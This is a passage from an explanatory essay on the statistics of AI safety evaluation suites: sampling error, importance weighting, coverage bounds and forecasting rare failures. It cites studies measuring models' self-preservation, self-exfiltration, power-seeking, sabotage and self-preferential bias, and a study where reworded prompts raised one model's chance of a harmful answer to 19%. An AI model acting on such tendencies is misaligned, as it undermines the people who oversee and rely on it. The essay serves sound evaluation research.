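A single transcript can show that a behaviour is possible. Someone has to read it to confirm that the judge scored it correctly, and a control condition should rule out that the target was only following instructions. The scenario must be one that could arise in real use, but it doesn't have to be common. Not finding such a transcript is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is impossible, because the behaviour may be rare.

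To claim that one model misbehaves more than another on the suite, an evaluator needs enough runs to rule out chance, which is often easy. In the earlier invented comparison, model A misbehaves in 32.3% of the suite and model B in 8.4%. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the 24-point difference is about 5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Closer models need more care. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models misbehave in 20% and 12% of 100 scenarios. If each model had its own scenarios, the standard error of the difference would be 5.2 points, and the 8-point gap could easily be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. The standard error is then

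√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.7 points and the gap becomes statistically significant.

In Bloom, a researcher can fix the prompts in advance only for single-turn tests. In longer runs, the simulated user and tools respond to what each target model does, so two targets soon face different scenarios. Comparing their rates is also unfair if researchers refined the scenarios against one of the models, as Lynch and colleagues did with one of their scenarios.

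For a suite's ranking of two models to hold in deployment, the suite has to cover everything the models will encounter. Unless one model does at least as badly as the other in every kind of scenario, the ranking also depends on how common each kind is in deployment, though an evaluator may need to know this only roughly. Models A and B do equally well with ambiguous instructions. A's misbehaviour rate is 30 points higher in sharp conflicts, and B's is 0.9 points higher on routine tasks. A is therefore worse overall only if there are more than three sharp conflicts for every 100 routine tasks. Anyone who has read a few hundred sessions from a deployment could probably tell whether it exceeds that ratio. Reliable rates for each kind of scenario are harder to get. Distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.1% from one of 1% on routine tasks takes roughly 1,000 routine runs of each model, and the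 suite has five.

Estimating the deployment rate requires full coverage, accurate weights, realistic scenarios and a judge that makes very few mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge catches 95% of real misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of innocent transcripts. On a suite with a true rate of 32.3%, the measured rate would be 31.4%. In a deployment with a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate would be 1.1%, and more than 90% of the flagged transcripts would be false alarms.

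### Reweighting with q/p

An evaluator who knows the deployment distribution can try to correct a suite rate by giving each run in scenario s a weight of q(s)/p(s). The generated distribution then cancels out:

Σ p(s) × [q(s)/p(s)] × f(s) = Σ q(s) f(s).

Statisticians call this reweighting importance sampling. In the invented example, the weights are 19 for a routine task (95% divided by 5%), 0.33 for ambiguous instructions and 0.00125 for a sharp conflict. Averaged over many suites, the reweighted results equal the true rates, 0.23% for A and 1.06% for B.

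The result from a single suite of 100 scenarios is nearly useless, though. One failure on a routine task adds 19 percentage points to the estimate, while one in a sharp conflict adds about a thousandth of a point. In 95 suites out of 100, model B fails none of its five routine tasks, and its estimated rate is usually about 0.01% or 0.34%, well below 1.06%. In the other five suites, the estimate is 19% or more.

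The usual way to express this loss is the effective sample size,

n / Σ (q²/p),

where n is the number of scenarios and the sum runs over the kinds of scenario. Here the sum is 18.07, so the 100 generated scenarios carry about as much information as 5.5 sessions drawn at random from deployment. Routine tasks account for nearly all of the sum, because they make up 95% of the work and only five of the scenarios.

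Researchers who estimate rare outputs have the same problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that when the sampling distribution gives too little probability to cases that matter, their weights can become extremely large and the estimate can collapse. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs makes the estimate more stable. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of models for code, estimates failure rates this way. In a suite that happened to have eight routine tasks, dividing by the number of runs could give a rate above 100%. Dividing by the sum of the weights never does, but neither formula adds information about routine tasks.

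The weights also depend on a good estimate of q. A random sample of 1,000 sessions from the invented deployment has a 37% chance of containing no sharp conflicts. An evaluator who relied on such a sample would give zero weight to the kind of scenario that causes 17% of model A's misbehaviour.

### Kinds of scenario that the suite never includes

Reweighting can't help with scenarios that the generator has zero probability p of producing. Work on importance sampling states this as a formal condition. For example, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) requires a sampling distribution that can produce every input on which the model sometimes fails.

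An evaluator can still bound the overall rate. If the set covers a share c of real use, and the behaviour occurs at rate f_c within that share, the overall rate lies between c × f_c and c × f_c + (1 − c). In an invented example, a set covers 90% of use and the target misbehaves in 0.2% of that part, which contributes 0.18 percentage points to the overall rate. The other 10% of use adds nothing if the target never misbehaves there and 10 points if it always does, so the overall rate lies between 0.18% and 10.18%.

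The width of that range equals the uncovered share, so more runs of the covered 90% would not narrow it. Raising coverage to 99% at the same behaviour rate would lower the upper limit from above 10% to about 1.2%.

The upper limit is a worst case, so it can help to calculate how high the misbehavior rate in uncovered sessions would have to be to change a decision. For the overall rate to reach 0.4%, the target would have to misbehave in 2.2% of the uncovered sessions, eleven times the rate in the covered ones. That is plausible if the uncovered sessions involve unfamiliar tools or unusual permissions, and much less plausible if they are more spreadsheet tasks.

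### Near-duplicates and error bars

Miller explains that error bars assume the questions in a test are random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For a generated suite, that population is everything the generator might have written, so the error bar measures uncertainty about the average under p. Near-duplicates violate the assumption even for p, because they aren't separate draws.

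Miller's correction measures how closely the results within a group of related questions move together:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If every group has m questions and any two scores in a group have correlation r, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times the naive variance. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and the earlier calculation for Bloom's diversity setting was an example.

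Raising the invented correlation in that example from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a design effect of 3.4, so the 50 runs (ten scenarios in five variants each) provide about as much information as 15 independent runs. If the measured rate is 30%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 6.5 if all 50 runs are treated as independent.

Miller found corrections of this size in real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points with the correction and 0.44 without it. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its corrected standard error was 1.88 times the uncorrected one, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. Translating a problem into ten languages is similar to setting one plot in ten industries. The correction for RACE-H, another reading test, was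 only 10%, so evaluators should calculate the correction for each suite rather than assume a typical value. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides routines for this.

The correction works only if the team groups scenarios by plot. If the team groups them by industry, it will count a plot that recurs in 20 industries as 20 independent draws.

Miller splits the variance of an estimated rate into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. Repeating each scenario reduces only the second part. If the scenarios' behaviour rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each scenario twice cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited repeats would cut it by two thirds. When the number of runs is fixed, a team that wants the suite rate does better to run new scenarios than to repeat old ones. Repeats are useful for learning how the target behaves in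 a single scenario.

Lowering the target's temperature would also remove randomness, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study. For example, a target that picks the harmful option 10% of the time in a simple two-way choice would never pick it at a temperature of zero.

### What zero failures rule out

The behaviour rate can be fairly high even when a test suite produces no failures. If the suite rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so zero failures in 100 runs mean, with 95% confidence, that the suite rate is below about 3%. The same rule gives the smallest rate that a sample is likely to detect. Sheahan and Carroll note that a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of them.

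The 3% limit holds only if the 100 scenarios are independent draws from the generator. If they are ten plots in ten versions each, and every version of a plot gives the same result, they count as only ten runs and the limit is 26%.

The upper limit on the failure rate in deployment is even weaker. The agent had no failures on the invented suite's five routine tasks, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% on such tasks. Routine tasks make up 95% of the deployment, so the deployment failure rate could be as high as 43%. If 100 sessions drawn at random from deployment had produced no failures, the limit would have been 3%.

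### Deciding how many runs each kind gets

A team that can plan ahead has a better option than reweighting a lopsided suite. In stratified sampling, it divides real use into kinds of scenario, or strata, decides how many runs to give each one, and combines the results using the deployment shares:

estimated rate = Σ q_k × (measured rate in kind k).

Suppose the team has 1,000 runs and uses 700 for routine tasks, 200 for ambiguous instructions and 100 for sharp conflicts. For model B, the standard error of the deployment rate is 0.36 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for 1,000 sessions drawn at random. The estimate is slightly less precise, but the team gets 100 sharp conflicts instead of about one, so it can also report that B misbehaves in roughly 10% of them.

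The method assumes that the team knows each kind's share of real use and that the scenarios within each kind resemble the real ones. When a model generates the scenarios, the resemblance is probably harder to get right than the shares. Even wording can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the model being tested. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the small open model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A typical rewording presumably has a smaller effect, but one or two scenarios are still a poor sample of their kind.

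Evaluators can also plan importance sampling in advance, by drawing more of the inputs that seem likely to cause failures. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compares it with stratified sampling for finding rare errors in classifiers, and concludes that neither is always better. Stratified sampling is robust when the strata reflect real differences, while importance sampling is efficient when errors are rare and the evaluator can reliably predict where they will occur. Evaluators can also combine the two by using importance sampling within each stratum.

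Ordinary sampling takes about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million. Kim and colleagues show that importance sampling can take far fewer under good conditions. They tested models on school mathematics problems made from templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and the failures clustered heavily. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b (at low reasoning effort) came from problems in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. The researchers' algorithm learned which values caused failures, sampled them more often, and used weights to correct for the oversampling. It also mixed in draws from the original distribution to keep the weights from becoming too large. In the best case, it needed 1/156 as many runs as uniform sampling.

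Kim and colleagues could calculate the weights exactly because they had defined the original distribution themselves, with every combination of values equally likely. Agent evaluators have no formula for the distribution of real use, but they can apply the same idea to a large sample of real sessions by running the risky-looking ones more often and recording each session's chance of selection. An evolutionary search that generates its own scenarios provides no record of these chances, so evaluators cannot correct its results afterwards.

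### Extrapolating to rare failures

An evaluator can't reweight a failure that never appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from near misses. A query that produces a harmless answer in one run may still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, which is the same quantity as f(s) for a single query.

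The method relies on the fact that the largest elicitation probabilities in a set grow predictably with the number of queries. Each query with an elicitation probability x gets a score of ψ = −log(−log x), which rises with x. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line,

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ. They then extend the line to values of n much larger than the test set and convert the resulting scores back into probabilities.

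In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 0.2%. The line through these two points predicts about 1.5% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 5.9% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues first tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time. An underestimate makes the AI model look safer than it is.

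Another experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to a two-stage evaluation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, along with multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration. The researchers forecast how probable the misaligned answer would be under the worst system prompt, and were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts are most needed when no system prompt in the test set has made the misaligned answer the likelier one. In those cases the average error was 0.14, only slightly better than the simpler model's 0.18. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

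Their method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. If a team applies it to a generated suite, it forecasts the worst of a million scenarios from the generator. That forecast could be far more or less severe than the worst of a million real sessions, and it excludes every kind of scenario the generator never produces. It also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail and on just ten queries. If those ten are versions of one plot, the forecast describes only that plot. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, whereas going from 100 scenarios to a million sessions a day would require a factor of 10,000.

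Measuring elicitation probabilities also takes a lot of compute, because a small probability takes thousands of runs to estimate. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues found a way to measure the probability of harmful answers in general with fewer runs. They changed a model's internal activations to make it misbehave more, sampled its answers, and weighted them to correct for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and repeatedly shifted compute to partial answers that seemed likely to end in the rare event.

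Both methods need access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use them on most commercial models. They also estimate only how a model responds to a given query, so the evaluator still needs to know how often users send queries like it. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case on unseen queries with good results, but they had split rewordings of the same requests at random between the test set and the unseen queries, so nearly every "unseen" query had another version in the test set.

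### How stable the rates and rankings are

Bloom offers some of the most direct evidence on whether results from a generated suite are repeatable. Gupta and colleagues first checked whether it could detect differences they had created. They used system prompts to give models ten unusual traits, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and compared each altered model with the normal one over 50 runs. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, where transcripts showed that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is good evidence that a suite can rank two models on a trait when the difference is large.

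Three suites generated from the same seed also gave similar rates, with mostly small standard deviations. Individual scenarios were less stable, especially those with middling average scores. This is partly arithmetic, because a scenario can average close to 1 or 10 on a 10-point scale only if nearly all its scores are near that end. Still, a suite with many middling scenarios will have a less stable rate, especially if their scores fall on both sides of the threshold of 7.

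The choice of judge also adds variation. The researchers had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, whereas GPT-5's scores varied considerably, particularly for self-preservation. A judge that always gives the same score can still be wrong, so this check doesn't replace comparison with human labels.

The evidence on rankings is weaker than it first appears. The table lists the Kendall's W values for Bloom's rankings of four Claude models by self-preferential bias, alongside the average value for random rankings, which is one divided by the number of settings compared.

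| What changed | Kendall's W | Average W for random rankings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Length of conversation | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked as the least biased model, which could by itself explain the two higher values. If one of four models always comes last and the other three are in random order, W averages about 0.7. The results therefore support ranking Sonnet 4.5 as the least biased on these suites, but they provide little evidence about the order of the other three.

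Bloom also ranked the four models similarly to Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers had given Bloom examples that mirrored the system card's test, so this shows that Bloom can reproduce an evaluation, not that a differently designed one would agree.

The ranking of models can also depend on how many times each scenario is run. Angell and colleagues counted how many of 313 harmful requests produced at least one harmful answer. With few samples per request, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples. By 10,000 samples, the Llama model had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%. An evaluator who reports the share of scenarios with at least one failure should therefore also report the number of runs, because more runs can raise that share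 but never lower it.

### Two very different tests that agree

The best evidence that a ranking from dramatic scenarios carries over to ordinary requests comes from Sheahan and Carroll. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of what to look for. They compared the results with Petri scores from a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike. They had to identify some of the essay's models by release date. Eleven models appeared in both sets. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

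The agreement is surprising because Petri's scenarios are synthetic, long and designed to bring out serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. One is that everyday chats carry a broad safety signal that also predicts how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The other, which they call more cautious, is that Petri's overall score largely reflects ordinary failures, such as making things up, complying too readily or following instructions poorly. In that case, the agreement would show that both methods track general quality, and would reveal little about rare and serious misconduct.

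Scoring each type of misconduct separately could help decide between the two explanations. The broad-signal explanation would look stronger if a model's rate of everyday errors on WildChat predicted how often it sabotages a task in Petri, even with ordinary failures excluded from the Petri score.

The age of the models may also explain some of the agreement. Both methods show a similar trend over time, and two tests that give newer models better results will agree closely if the 11 models span several generations. Developers usually need to make a harder comparison, between a new model and the one just before it. The judge, an OpenAI model, could also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also from OpenAI and could share that preference.

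Agreement with real use was weaker. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by how often each type of misbehaviour occurred in WildChat, and again by how often it occurred in production. The average rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57, clearly better than chance but far below 0.973, even though the WildChat conversations came from real users. Rankings based on difficult prompts can do worse, as Williams and colleagues found with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts.

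These results suggest that a generated suite may be good enough to tell a much safer model from a less safe one, at least for ordinary failures. They give little reason to trust it for choosing between two similar models, or for predicting which of the two will commit a specific kind of misconduct more often.

### What to report beside a rate

A rate from a generated suite is much more useful if its authors also report:

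- the seed, the generator, the models that played the user and the tools, the judge, and the score that counts as a failure
- the number of scenarios, distinct plots and runs per scenario, with a standard error that accounts for repeated plots
- how the team chose the scenarios, including any trial runs, and which models it used to refine them
- which runs it left out, and why
- the rate and number of runs for each kind of scenario
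- the source and dates of any real sessions it used to set the weights, and the share of those sessions that the suite covers

Excluding runs for sensible reasons can still change a rate. When Gupta and colleagues removed runs that the judge had marked as unrealistic, invalid or recognised by the model as a test, Sonnet 4.5's rate of self-preferential bias rose slightly.

The rates for each kind of scenario are probably the most valuable figures, because readers can weight them by how often each kind occurs in their own deployment. A bank and a software company could calculate different overall rates from the same results. They would also see at once if the suite had too few runs of the work they do most.

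For model B in the invented example, a typical result might be 8 failures in 80 sharp conflicts, none in 15 scenarios with ambiguous instructions and none in 5 routine tasks. A more accurate and informative summary than "8% misbehaviour" would be that B misbehaved in 10% of the sharp conflicts, that it did so less often than A, and that five routine tasks are too few to estimate how often it will misbehave in deployment.
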